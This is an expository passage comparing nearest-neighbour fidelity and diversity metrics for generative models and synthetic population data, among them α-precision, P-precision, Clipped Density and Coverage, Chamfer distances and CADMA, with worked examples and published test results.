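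Papers on synthetic tables often report a simpler version of α-precision. *Creation begins with understanding* uses one from the software library SynthCity, which skips the trained embedding, rescales the columns and measures distances from the centre of the real data. In the four-point example, that centre is 3.25, in the gap between the real points at 2 and 10. The shortest interval containing three of the four real points runs from 0 to 2 and contains half of the outputs. But the ball around 3.25 that contains three real points runs from 0 to 6.5 and contains three of the four outputs. α-precision at 0.75 is therefore 0.75, the ideal value, and the output at 5 counts as more typical than the real points at 0 and 1 because it is closer to the centre.

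The simple version can fail even without an outlier. Suppose people live in four villages, five kilometres north, east, south and west of a town centre. A model puts the villages five kilometres to the north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. All the distances from the centre are correct, so α-precision is perfect, although nobody lives where the model puts the villages.

The evidence for the full version is better, though it comes from the metric's inventors. Alaa and colleagues trained four generators on records of 99,557 Covid patients in Brazil, then trained a model on each synthetic data set to predict which patients died. They tested these models on real patients, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Integrated α-precision ranked the generators in the same order as this test did. The model trained on the data set it ranked first scored 0.79, while the model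 trained on the data set with the highest ordinary precision scored 0.55. Four generators and one data set are not much evidence, but the gap is large.

### One radius for all points

Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, object that Density remains vulnerable when there are several outliers. The balls of *s* outliers can all overlap, and an output in the overlap scores *s*/*k*. With 50,000 real points and *k* = 5, a single output could in principle score 10,000 if it lay in every ball.

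They make two changes. Every point gets the same radius *R*, a multiple *a* of the average distance to the *k*-th neighbour. And in place of a yes-or-no test, the chance that an output belongs to the support near a real point falls in a straight line from 1 at the point itself to 0 at distance *R*:

$$p_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\|X_i - Y_j\|}{R}\Big), \qquad \text{P-precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1 - p_{ij})\Big]$$

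The product is the probability that the output belongs to none of the real points' surroundings if these events are independent, which Park and Kim assume for convenience. P-recall is computed the same way, with the real and generated sets swapped.

With *k* = 1 and the paper's setting of *a* = 1.2, the average neighbour distance in the example is 2.75 and *R* is 3.3. The outputs at 0.5 and 1.5 each score 0.99, the output at 5 scores 0.09 and the output at 17 scores 0. P-precision is therefore 0.52, a sensible result. P-recall is 0.75 because the real point at 10 scores only 0.05.

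Park and Kim tested the effect of outliers using ImageNet photographs and images from a diffusion model. They set aside the most isolated 5 percent of the real images, then gradually put them back in place of less isolated ones. Precision rose by 0.2 and P-precision by 0.05. Density at first rose less than precision but eventually overtook it.

Outliers can inflate P-precision because *R* is an average. If the outlier in the example were at 100 instead of 10, *R* would be 30.3, and P-precision would rise to 0.96 with the same outputs. The effect is small when one point in 10,000 is an outlier, but not when a sizeable share of the points are.

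### Clipping

A median does not have this weakness. Salvy and colleagues keep the structure of Density but limit each ball's radius to the median radius, and limit each output's contribution to 1:

$$r'_i = \min\big(r_k(X_i),\, \operatorname{median}_l\, r_k(X_l)\big), \qquad \text{raw score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[Y_j \in B(X_i, r'_i)\big],\; 1\Big)$$

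The median radius in the example is 1, so the outlier's ball shrinks to the stretch from 9 to 11:

| Generated point | Balls containing it | Balls after clipping the radii | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The raw score is 0.5, which matches the fraction of outputs that are close to real points. Both limits are necessary, because removing either one would raise the score to 1. Without the limit on contributions, the two good outputs would contribute 2 each. Without the limit on radii, all four outputs would contribute 1 each. Moving the outlier to 100 does not change any of these scores.

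The final score, Clipped Density, is the raw score divided by a baseline, which is the real data's own score. The baseline is calculated by counting, for each real point, the clipped balls of other real points that contain it. In the example, 0, 1 and 2 each score 1 and the outlier scores 0, so the baseline is 0.75 and Clipped Density is 0.67. Salvy and colleagues cap the result at 1.

Clipped Coverage changes Coverage in a similar way. A real point counts fully only if its ball contains at least *k* generated points, and otherwise counts in proportion to the number it contains. The radii are unchanged, because each ball must contain *k* real neighbours for the comparison to be fair. Clipped Coverage therefore doesn't correct for the outlier in the example. At *k* = 1 its raw score equals Coverage, and both are 1 in the example.

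This raw score also needs calibration. If *M* generated and *N* real points come from the same distribution, Salvy and colleagues prove that its expected value is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min\Big(\frac{j}{k}, 1\Big)\binom{M}{j}\frac{\mathrm{B}(k+j,\; M-j+N-k)}{\mathrm{B}(k,\; N-k)}$$

where B is the beta function. The factor after the minimum is the probability that a ball contains exactly *j* generated points. If a share *x* of the outputs is so bad that they lie in no ball at all, the same formula applies with (1 − *x*)*M* outputs. With *k* = 5 and large samples of equal size, a perfect model has an expected raw score of about 0.75, and a model with half its output ruined has one of about 0.47. The calibration converts these values to 1 and 0.5, and does the same for every share in between. Plain Coverage would fall only from 0.97 to 0.87.

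Like count-aware diversity in the Montreal study, Clipped Coverage therefore falls when a model produces infeasible records. A planner who can recognise the ruined half could generate twice as many people, delete that half and still have a full-sized population. That planner would prefer support recall, which is still 1 if the other half is perfect. If the ruined half has to stay in, only half of the synthetic population can represent real people, and the Clipped Coverage of 0.5 is the better description.

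### The CIFAR-10 tests

Salvy and colleagues tested their scores and several older ones on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They mostly used 2,500 photographs from each class as the real data and another 2,500 from each as the "generated" data, so they knew the correct scores. They took the embeddings from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels.

The mode-dropping test gradually replaced the generated set's photographs of nine classes with photographs of the tenth. Every picture was still real, so a precision score should not have changed. Most scores passed, including Clipped Density. Two, symmetric precision and Precision Cover, failed because they also responded to the missing classes. Symmetric precision takes the lower of ordinary precision and a second version with the balls around the generated data. Precision Cover counts a ball only if it contains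 several points.

In the matched-outlier test, an equal and growing share of each set was replaced with images of pure noise. The two sets still had the same distribution, so again no score should have changed, but α-precision, P-precision and P-recall all drifted. The averaged radius is a likely cause of the drift in Park and Kim's scores.

Outliers distorted ordinary precision, Density and recall in a test on artificial data by Salvy and colleagues. They drew two clouds of 25,000 points from a Gaussian in 32 dimensions, one standing for real data and the other for generated data. They added one outlier to each, on opposite sides, and slid the generated cloud past the real one. A correct score would fall equally in both directions. Precision and Density fell less when the generated cloud moved towards the real outlier, because that outlier's ball covered some of the generated points. Recall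 was distorted when the generated cloud moved away from its own outlier, because that outlier's ball grew until it covered the real data.

The last test put a growing share of noise images into the generated set only. Most precision scores fell linearly, as expected of an average over outputs. Clipped Coverage was the only coverage score that also fell linearly, but this is less impressive because Salvy and colleagues had calibrated it for this case, in which the bad outputs lie outside every ball.

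Other researchers tested these metrics in the *CADMA* paper. In one test, they moved CIFAR-10 photographs from nine classes into the tenth, so that the correct coverage fell from 1 to 0.1. Over four such tests, on photographs and Gaussian data, the average error was 0.035 for Clipped Coverage, 0.174 for P-recall, 0.209 for Coverage, 0.213 for recall and 0.355 for β-recall.

Their own score had an error of 0.027. It pairs real points with generated points inside their balls, using no point twice, and divides the largest possible number of pairs by the number of real points. They also limit the radii, but to the average instead of the median. In the four-point example that limit is 2.75, which leaves no output in the ball around the real point at 10. Only two pairs are possible, so the score is 0.5, whereas Coverage and Clipped Coverage are both 1. If each ball contained only exact copies of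 its centre, this score would equal count-aware diversity.

### What the clipped scores reveal about real models

The case for clipping does not rest only on constructed examples. Salvy and colleagues also scored existing generators trained on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Density | Density with clipped radii | Clipped Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResFlow | 2.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 1.74 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
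| NVAE, a VAE | 1.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PFGM++, related to diffusion models | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The five models with the highest Density, three of which are in the table, all have a Clipped Density of 0.01 or less. For ResFlow, 48,373 of the 50,000 real images had no generated image in their ball, while four had more than 10,000 each. One of the four showed a ship that appeared almost entirely grey, and another showed a cat on an object of the same colour. A weak model can put a large part of its output in the balls of such outliers, although Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had expected few generated images to land there.

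Salvy and colleagues want their scores to be meaningful without comparison to another model. A model that scores 0.4 does as well as a mixture of 40 percent real images and 60 percent noise. The best models on CIFAR-10 score about 0.4, but Salvy and colleagues warn against concluding that 60 percent of their images are noise. A GAN trained on chest X-rays had a Clipped Density of 0.06 and a Clipped Coverage of 0.03, which they consider a clear sign that it is not ready for medical use. On three of four image collections, both scores correlated at more than 0.8 with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. On the fourth, a collection of faces, they found no significant correlation.

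A model can get a perfect Clipped Density score while avoiding the sparse regions where real images also occur, much as a population generator can raise its precision by producing only common kinds of people. On ImageNet, one diffusion model did this with guidance, a technique that pushes its output towards typical examples. It scored 1.00 with guidance and 0.74 without it. Its raw score with guidance was 0.63, above the roughly 0.39 that real images score, but the reduction to 1 hides the difference.

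Salvy and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are not exhaustive and that they have no theory of how the scores behave as the samples grow without limit. The scores do not detect a model that copies its training data, for which Alaa and colleagues had proposed a separate "authenticity" score. It is still unclear which embedding to use. Further failures appear in other researchers' sanity checks and in data with many dimensions. In tables of categorical data, duplicate records can give a ball a radius of zero.

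### When all the balls are too large

Clipping at the median only affects balls that are large compared with the others, so it doesn't help when all of them are too large. Vashist and colleagues show two sets of points in the plane that form different pentagons, neither with an outlier. With *k* = 1, precision, recall and Coverage are all 1 and Density is 2.5. The two sets also have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them, on which the FID is based, is zero.

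They found a similar insensitivity in images. They took 5,000 photographs and added increasing noise to a compressed version of each one. The resulting images looked worse, but precision stayed at 1.00 at every noise level and Coverage never fell below 0.99. The test is a somewhat unfair check of ball-based metrics because, unlike a newly generated image, each damaged photograph had its original in the reference set and so started at the centre of a ball.

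Vashist and colleagues also object that the scores depend heavily on *k*. For 10,000 images from a recent one-step generator, precision rose from 0.52 at *k* = 1 to 0.78 at *k* = 3 and 0.95 at *k* = 10, while Coverage rose from 0.50 to 0.88 and 1.00. But Naeem and colleagues' formula gives almost exactly the same Coverage values for a perfect model (0.5, 0.875 and 0.999), so one can predict Coverage's dependence on *k* and correct for it. The more serious problem is that Coverage, on these embeddings, could not distinguish the generator from a source of real photographs.

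Their alternative averages nearest-neighbour distances instead of using balls. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated point to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real point to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. In the four-point example, they are 2.75 and 1.63. Both scores rose steadily as Vashist and colleagues added noise to the photographs.

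Averages of distances are also sensitive to outliers. If the output at 17 moved to 1,000, Chamfer-Fidelity would rise from 2.75 to 248.5, even with the other three outputs unchanged. The scores also have no fixed value for a perfect model, so they need to be compared with the scores of a set of real images. In Vashist and colleagues' tests with 10,000 images on each side, real photographs had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.59 and the one-step generator had 10.50, so the generator's images appeared slightly more realistic than the real photographs.

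## High dimensions and disagreement between metrics

In high-dimensional spaces, geometry alone can make generated data look more realistic than they are. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) demonstrates this with real data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and generated data on the surface of a second sphere with the same centre but a different radius. The two surfaces do not intersect, so precision and recall should both be close to zero unless the radii are almost equal.

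The nearest-neighbour estimates behave this way in two dimensions. But as the number of dimensions grows, precision climbs towards 1 when the generated sphere is smaller than the real one, and drops towards 0 when it is even slightly larger. Recall does the reverse. A model whose samples lie far inside the real data can therefore get much higher precision than one whose samples lie just outside.

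### Why it helps to be inside

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, two random points on the unit sphere of real data are therefore about √2 apart, and with enough dimensions even the nearest of several thousand points is only a little closer. Each nearest-neighbour ball around a real point then has a radius of about √2, larger than the sphere's radius of 1.

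A generated point at distance *r* from the centre is also nearly at right angles to every real point, so it is about √(1 + *r*²) away from each of them. Precision compares this distance with the radius of the real balls, √2. Recall compares it with the radius of the generated balls, *r*√2:

$$\sqrt{1+r^2} < \sqrt{2} \iff r < 1, \qquad \sqrt{1+r^2} < r\sqrt{2} \iff r > 1$$

A generated point therefore counts as realistic if and only if it lies inside the real sphere. Even a model that produced only the sphere's centre, the average of all the real data, would have a precision of 1.

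Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed state this as two limits that hold if the number of samples grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their proofs have a gap. The proof for points inside the sphere requires almost the whole surface to be at least √2 away from a given point on it, and the proof for points outside requires almost the whole surface to be at most √2 away. By symmetry, each is true of only half the surface. The calculation above still holds if the difference between the two radii stays fixed as the number of dimensions increases. In their experiments, more samples reduced the asymmetry in 16 dimensions but made almost no visible difference above 64 dimensions.

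They also found the asymmetry in photographs of celebrities and in CIFAR-10. They changed the contrast of one set of real images, treated that set as a model's output, and compared it with another set using embeddings from VGG16, an image-recognition network. Lowering the contrast moves the embeddings inwards, and raising it moves them outwards. Washed-out images with 40 percent of the original contrast had higher precision than unaltered photographs. Overexposed images with doubled contrast had higher recall than the washed-out ones, although both sets contained the same variety of subjects. A network with random weights gave similar results, so the asymmetry does not come from what VGG16 learned.

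Many generators have a setting, such as truncation in StyleGAN, that pulls their output towards typical examples. Some of the precision gained this way may come from geometry rather than better images, but the contrast test cannot determine whether it does.

### Drawing balls around both sets

Drawing the balls around generated points instead of real ones moves the error to the other side of the real sphere, and Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed use this to correct it. Alongside ordinary precision, they compute the share of generated points whose own ball contains a real point. This complement is high outside the real sphere and low inside it, the reverse of ordinary precision. Symmetric precision is the lower of the two values, so it is low on both sides. Symmetric recall is the lower of ordinary recall and Coverage. In the contrast test, both symmetric scores stayed below 0.5 for strongly washed-out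 and strongly overexposed images.

Symmetric precision depends on how many records the model generates, because the balls around generated points shrink as their number grows. Suppose that *N* real and *M* generated records come from the same distribution and that *k* is 1. The complement then counts a generated point only if its nearest neighbour across both sets is real, which happens with a probability of about *N*/(*N* + *M*). Vashist and colleagues scored real photographs as if a model had generated them, against a reference set of 10,000. Symmetric precision was 0.50 for 10,000 photographs, 0.25 for 30,000 and 0.17 for 50,000, as the formula predicts, while ordinary precision stayed at 0.51.

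Equal set sizes do not solve the problem when a model drops modes. If the model generates only one of ten equal modes, its points there are ten times as dense as the real ones. With *k* = 5, the chance that a generated point's ball contains a real point is 1 − (10/11)<sup>5</sup>, or about 38 percent, so symmetric precision is at most about 0.38 even if every output is perfect.

Cheema and Urner (2023), in *Precision Recall Cover*, draw balls in the same positions as these complements but require each ball to contain a minimum amount of the other distribution. Write *B<sub>Q</sub>*(*y*, β) for the smallest ball around *y* that contains a share β of the generated distribution *Q*, and *B<sub>P</sub>*(*x*, β) for the same kind of ball in the real distribution *P*. Then

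$$\text{precision cover} = \Pr_{y \sim Q}\big[P(B_Q(y,\beta)) \geq \alpha\big], \qquad \text{recall cover} = \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[Q(B_P(x,\beta)) \geq \alpha\big]$$

When cover is computed from samples, a point counts as covered if the ball reaching to its *k*′-th nearest neighbour in its own set contains at least *k* points from the other set. The usual settings for 1,000 records are *k*′ = 13 and *k* = 5, with *k* generally about a third of *k*′. A model that gives the countryside a probability of one in a billion then gets a recall cover of about one half, because the balls around rural people contain no generated points.

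But precision cover is even more sensitive to dropped modes than symmetric precision is. In the example with ten modes, a ball with 13 generated neighbours contains only 1.3 real points on average, far fewer than the required 5, so precision cover falls close to zero.

Unlike the earlier nearest-neighbour scores, these scores are defined for whole distributions as well as for samples. Cheema and Urner prove that they approach support precision and recall as α and β shrink, and that, with enough data, the sample version correctly identifies well-covered regions. The second guarantee requires *k* to exceed 9((*d* + 1) ln 2*m* + ln(8/δ)), where *d* is the number of dimensions, *m* the number of generated points and 2δ the permitted probability of error. For 10,000 points in 64 dimensions and a 5 percent chance of error, *k* would have to exceed 5,800. Each ball would then have to contain more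 than 17,000 neighbours, but the set has only 10,000 points, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Six pairs of metrics in fifteen tests

Researchers who propose a metric usually test it on the problem it was meant to solve. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) collected such tests from earlier papers, added some for tabular data, and applied them all to six pairs of metrics, which did not include Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage. Most of the tests compare two sets of 1,000 points from simple distributions, so the right answer is clear.

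In one test, a Gaussian slides past an identical one. Its "purpose" criterion requires the score to be at least 0.2 higher when the two coincide than when they are far apart. Its "bounds" criterion is stricter and requires a score within 0.05 of 1 when they coincide and within 0.05 of 0 at the ends. A metric must pass in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Adding up the published passes gives the following totals:

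| Pair of metrics | Fidelity: purpose (of 14) | Fidelity: bounds (of 13) | Diversity: purpose (of 14) | Diversity: bounds (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Density and Coverage | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| P-precision and P-recall | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

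No metric did well on all the tests. α-precision and β-recall, which van Breugel and van der Schaar also helped to devise, did no better than the others. Only symmetric precision and recall passed both criteria on the spheres, but symmetric precision failed every test of dropped modes.

The totals treat all tests as equally important, and some bounds failures only show that a metric lacks calibration. Comparing the model with a fresh sample of real data would partly correct for this. It would also help with integrated α-precision, whose best attainable value in several of the 64-dimensional tests was about 0.5, a value that indicated poor data in lower dimensions.

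Density reached about 200 in some high-dimensional tests, compared with about 1 for identical distributions. This happens because a generated point well inside the real sphere lies in all 1,000 balls around the real points, and dividing by *k* = 5 gives 200.

### What every metric missed

One test gives the real and generated data the same distribution in up to 1,000 dimensions and shifts the generated data by six standard deviations in one additional dimension. The shift is obvious in that dimension alone, but it has little effect on the overall distance between points. With 1,000 shared dimensions, the squared distance between two real points averages 2,002 and varies by about 90, and the shift adds only 36. Every metric failed the purpose criterion. α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing, which Räisä and colleagues attribute to the trained embedding those two metrics use. The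 same difficulty arises when a synthetic record of a person has one impossible value among dozens of plausible ones.

Another test uses two cubes with sides of length 1, shifted equally along every axis until they share 20 percent of their volume. Support precision and recall are both 0.2. In 64 dimensions, this takes a shift of only 0.025 per axis, a total distance of 0.2, while two random points in a cube are about 3.3 apart. Distance-based methods therefore treat the cubes as nearly identical. No metric was close to 0.2 at every dimensionality tested, and none had reached a stable value when both sets had 1,000 points.

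The data do contain the information, though. If one checked only whether each coordinate of a generated point falls within that coordinate's range across 1,000 real points, about 19 percent of the generated points would pass. This check works because the cube's sides line up with the axes, and it would miss errors that involve several coordinates at once.

In a third test, one set contains values from a Gaussian and the other contains the same kind of values rounded to whole numbers. Every metric failed this test too, mostly when the rounding was very fine. This failure matters less because rounding changes each value by at most a half, which is small if the values spread over thousands, and a planner who needs whole numbers can round the output.

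All six diversity scores also failed the purpose criterion when the model produced a single wide mode in place of two separate real ones. Räisä and colleagues would have accepted either a high score, because the wide mode covers both real modes, or a low one, because the model puts too little probability on them. None of the scores gave either result consistently.

### Advice and objections

Räisä and colleagues turn the results into advice for particular uses:

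| What the evaluation has to do | Their advice |
|---|---|
| Detect dropped, merged or invented modes | Prefer precision, P-precision and P-recall |
| Withstand outliers | Avoid precision, recall and symmetric precision |
| Separate nearby surfaces, such as the two spheres | Prefer symmetric precision, symmetric recall and α-precision |
| Separate shapes that surround one another | Avoid precision cover, and prefer β-recall for diversity |
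| Find an error in one dimension among many, or detect rounding | No current metric is adequate |
| Decide whether a model is good in absolute terms | No current metric is adequate |

Real data often have both outliers and several modes. One of these features favors ordinary precision but the other rules it out, which leaves P-precision and P-recall. If several metrics remain suitable, Räisä and colleagues advise computing all of them to see whether they lead to the same conclusion. They also advise checking how the scores change with the size of the real data set, because that size can depend on minor decisions such as how to treat missing values.

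They answer three objections. One is that the tests are artificial. They reply that simple distributions isolate one problem at a time, and that a metric that fails on them is unlikely to work on harder data. This reply is persuasive for dropped modes and outliers, but less so for cubes in 64 dimensions, since real data may never look like that.

Every metric fails many tests, so each would still fail some even if a reader discarded a few tests as flawed or irrelevant. However, several failures have the same cause, the way Euclidean distance behaves in high dimensions, and others come from missing calibration. A single improvement could therefore turn many failures into passes.

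The last objection is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. Räisä and colleagues agree, and say they do not want reviewers to reject a new metric because it fails some of the tests. They argue that users need to know which failures could affect their own data.

### Recall against Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues constructed two pentagons on which precision, recall and Coverage are all perfect, and which resemble the sphere example on a small scale. The real set has five points on a circle of radius 1, with about 1.18 between neighbours, so each ball reaches past the centre. The generated set is a larger, rotated pentagon plus a point at the centre. Symmetric precision and recall are also 1, because the generated balls are just as oversized. Any estimate of the shape from only five points would be rough, but the example matters because thousands of points can be equally sparse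 in high dimensions.

Vashist and colleagues then compared 32 image models and settings. IMM, which generates an image in one step, had a recall of 0.38 on DINOv2 embeddings, and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 had 0.35 with 250 steps. They call this ranking unreliable because DiT is better on every other measure in their table. One of these is Chamfer-Coverage, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one, where lower is better. DiT scored 53.9 and IMM scored 60.0.

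That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because apart from recall, only Chamfer-Coverage in the table is meant to isolate diversity. The other measures capture realism or a mix of the two, and a one-step model could well produce worse but more varied pictures. Recall may still be wrong here, since poor images that are far apart have large balls, but its disagreement with the proposed replacement cannot show which of the two is wrong.

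Their controlled tests are more informative. The first used 50,000 real photographs as the generated set and gradually raised the combined share of 100 of the 1,000 classes from 10 to 90 percent. Recall rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74, although the other 900 classes had become rare. Chamfer-Coverage correctly worsened, from 10.1 to 11.1. Another test replaced most of the photographs with copies of the rest, so that each remaining photograph appeared five times. Recall fell to exactly zero because every third-nearest neighbour was now a copy at distance zero, while Chamfer-Coverage worsened only from 10.1 to 10.5.

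Chamfer-Coverage does not isolate diversity either. Adding noise to photographs raised Chamfer-Fidelity from 31.4 to 35.0 and Chamfer-Coverage by almost the same amount, although precision stayed at 1.00 and the variety of subjects did not change. When whole classes were missing, however, only Chamfer-Coverage worsened.

Vashist and colleagues also want a diversity score to improve as the generated set grows. When real photographs stood in for generated images, Chamfer-Coverage on Inception embeddings improved from 10.57 for 10,000 images to 9.56 for 50,000, while recall stayed at about 0.5. They count recall's lack of change against it. Räisä and colleagues instead fail a score that keeps changing after 1,000 generated records. Which requirement to use depends on what one wants to measure. A planner who needs a population of fixed size may care how well that particular set covers the real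 people, but someone comparing models does not want a score that improves just because the same model produced more output.

On DINOv2 embeddings, increasing the output from 10,000 to 50,000 real photographs improved Chamfer-Coverage by 14 percent. That is more than the improvement of about 10 percent from replacing one-step IMM with 250-step DiT in the model comparison, which used 100,000 images on each side.

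Chamfer scores computed on raw embeddings have no upper limit. In their main comparison, Vashist and colleagues rescale every embedding to length 1 and multiply the distances by 100, so no score can exceed 200. The models' Chamfer-Fidelity scores lie between 52 and 82, but the comparison includes no score for fresh photographs, so it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains.

A lower Chamfer distance does not always mean a better model. On a high-dimensional unit sphere, a perfect model's points are about √2 from the nearest real point. A useless model that produced only the centre would get better Chamfer scores in both directions, because the centre is at distance 1 from every real point. Neighbours in real embeddings may be closer than in this extreme case, which would weaken the effect. It could still help explain why a one-step generator scored slightly better than real photographs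 on Inception embeddings. Rescaling embeddings to length 1 prevents a model from gaining in this particular way. A large difference in either direction between a model's score and that of fresh real data should therefore be treated as an error.

### Separating dropped modes from overproduced ones

*CADMA*, which dates from November 2026, pairs real and generated points without using any point twice, and this pairing yields two scores besides coverage. Take *N* real and *N* generated points. Let *R* be the number of real points with at least one generated point in their ball, *G* the number of generated points in at least one ball, and *T* the largest possible number of pairs. *CADMA* defines

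$$\text{effective coverage} = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{R - T}{N}, \qquad \text{collapse} = \frac{G - T}{N}$$

When computed using balls with *CADMA*'s limited radii, coverage equals effective coverage plus drop, and precision equals effective coverage plus collapse.

Suppose the real data contain 50 people in the city and 50 in the countryside, and that each ball covers everyone in the same area but nobody else. Three models that each generate 100 people would score as follows:

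| Generated people | Effective coverage | Drop | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 city, 10 countryside | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 city, 10 countryside, 40 infeasible | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100 city | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two models have the same effective coverage, but the collapse score shows that only one of them produces too many city people. The drop score is easy to misread because it counts only real points that have some generated point nearby, so it is zero for the model that leaves out the countryside completely. *CADMA* acknowledges this, and a reader has to check effective coverage as well.

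The main evidence is that *CADMA* had a slightly lower average error than Clipped Coverage across four controlled tests, although Clipped Coverage did slightly better in one of them. In all four, the correct score was the share of real probability that the output still represented in the right proportions. Support recall should instead stay at 1 as long as every mode still appears, so some of its measured "error" comes from this difference in definition.

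On trained models, *CADMA* again relies partly on agreement with expectations. It reports that GANs had a higher median collapse score than diffusion models on ImageNet (0.057 against 0.041), which fits GANs' reputation for mode collapse. But this compares three GANs with six diffusion models, and a diffusion model, DiT with strong guidance, had the highest score, 0.145.

That result is more useful as an example of what the extra scores can detect. Strong guidance improved DiT on two scores, raising precision from 0.73 to 0.93 and effective coverage from 0.79 to 0.83. But it also raised the collapse score from 0.04 to 0.15, which suggests that the images had become concentrated around typical examples. Effective coverage also depends on fidelity, and it rose because more images were realistic enough to pair.

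The method needs larger neighbourhoods than most. With small values of *k*, two matched sets of real photographs had an effective coverage well below 1. *CADMA* uses *k* = 70 in most tests but 20 for the large image collections. The method also requires sets of equal size, and *CADMA* tests it only on images and artificial points.

### What *k* and the embedding change

When *k* increased from 1 to 3, the one-step generator's precision rose from 0.52 to 0.78. In other tests by Vashist and colleagues, precision for real photographs rose by almost the same amount, from 0.51 to about 0.76. The generator's images therefore looked about as realistic as real photographs at both settings.

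The ranking of models was also fairly stable. In the comparison of 32 models and settings, precision and recall rose for every model when *k* increased from 1 to 3, often roughly doubling, but only models with similar scores changed places in the ranking. One-step IMM still had higher recall than DiT (0.65 against 0.61). Scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing *k*, but the choice of *k* explains little of the disagreement about which model is better.

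Changing the embedding can reverse a ranking. The clearest evidence comes from the Fréchet distance, which Vashist and colleagues computed on both Inception and DINOv2 embeddings. A one-step version of the image model JiT-H, trained with a loss based on the Inception distance, scored 0.39 on Inception embeddings, better than the ordinary 99-step version's 1.65. On DINOv2 embeddings, the one-step version scored 124, worse than the ordinary version's 80. Training against one embedding can evidently improve the score on that embedding while making it worse on another.

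Even rescaling the same embedding can change which model has higher precision. On raw DINOv2 embeddings with *k* = 1, BigGAN, an old GAN, had a precision of 0.23, slightly above the 0.22 of iMF-XL/2, a much newer one-step model. After the embeddings were rescaled to length 1, BigGAN had 0.12 and iMF-XL/2 had 0.20. The sphere effect would produce this pattern if BigGAN's raw embeddings tended to be shorter than those of real images, and so lay inside the sphere. Vashist and colleagues do not report the lengths.

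Vashist and colleagues and *CADMA* both prefer DINOv2 to Inception, citing earlier research that found it closer to human judgements of images. But a better embedding would not remove all the disagreement between metrics, because the sphere asymmetry appears in artificial data without any embedding, and recall and Chamfer-Coverage ranked IMM and DiT differently on the same DINOv2 embeddings.

Differences between studies are harder to explain. Vashist and colleagues found that the largest version of the image generator VAR had better recall and Chamfer-Coverage than the next largest, while *CADMA* reported slightly higher effective coverage for the smaller model (0.800 against 0.795). The two studies used different formulas, DINOv2 sizes and numbers of images, and the 0.005 gap could be noise.

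## Measuring distance between categories and between texts

Researchers designed the nearest-neighbour scores for data in which two points almost never coincide. Survey records made of categories often coincide, so exact matching is possible and it is unclear whether distance between them is meaningful. Texts hardly ever coincide, so distance is usually the only option.

### Distances between one-hot records

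If two records differ in one attribute, their one-hot vectors differ in two entries, because each has a 1 where the other has a 0. Each of these entries adds 1 to the squared distance, so two records that differ in *m* attributes are √(2*m*) apart. The Korean survey has 13 attributes, so the distance between any two of its million records can take only 14 values, from 0 to √26, or about 5.1.

Because there are so few possible distances, many combinations are equally far from a given record. For any person in the Korean data, 57 conceivable combinations differ in exactly one attribute, 1,398 in two and 19,696 in three. If a record's *k*-th nearest neighbour differs from it in three attributes, its nearest-neighbour ball contains all of these combinations and the record's own, 21,152 in total, whether or not such people can exist.

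Common combinations have the opposite problem. If more than *k* people share a combination, each has at least *k* neighbours at distance zero, so their balls have a radius of zero and contain only exact copies. The size of a ball therefore depends on how many people share a combination, and people with rare combinations get the largest balls.

### A child with a driving licence

Suppose that the real data describe five people by age, licence and household size. One is a child without a licence in a household of three, and another is a child without a licence in a household of four. The other three are identical adults with licences in households of two. With *k* = 1, each child's nearest neighbour is the other child, who differs in one attribute, so both children's balls have a radius of √2. The adults' balls have a radius of zero. A model generates four people:

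| Generated person | In a ball? | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|
| Child, no licence, household of three | yes | yes |
| Child, licence, household of three | yes | no |
| Adult, licence, household of two | yes | yes |
| Adult, licence, household of three | no | no |

The licensed child differs from a real child only in having a licence, which is a distance of √2, so nearest-neighbour precision counts this impossible person as realistic. The adult in a household of three is plausible but lies outside every ball, so nearest-neighbour precision counts this person as unrealistic. Exact matching also wrongly rejects this adult, but it correctly rejects the child. Nearest-neighbour precision is 0.75, while exact matching gives 0.5.

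Recall has the same weakness. If a model generated only licensed children, in households of three and four, the balls around them would contain both real children, who would then count as covered.

The licensed child lies exactly on the edge of a ball. This almost never happens in continuous data, so whether the edge counts as inside makes no difference there. Here, if the software requires a distance strictly smaller than the radius, it excludes both the licensed child and the exact copy of the adults, for which the distance and the radius are both zero. Precision then falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Rounding errors in the computed distances can have similar effects.

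The choice of *k* matters just as much. Each adult has only two copies, so at *k* = 3 the third-nearest neighbour is a child who differs in all three attributes. The adults' balls then contain every possible person, so precision is 1 for any model.

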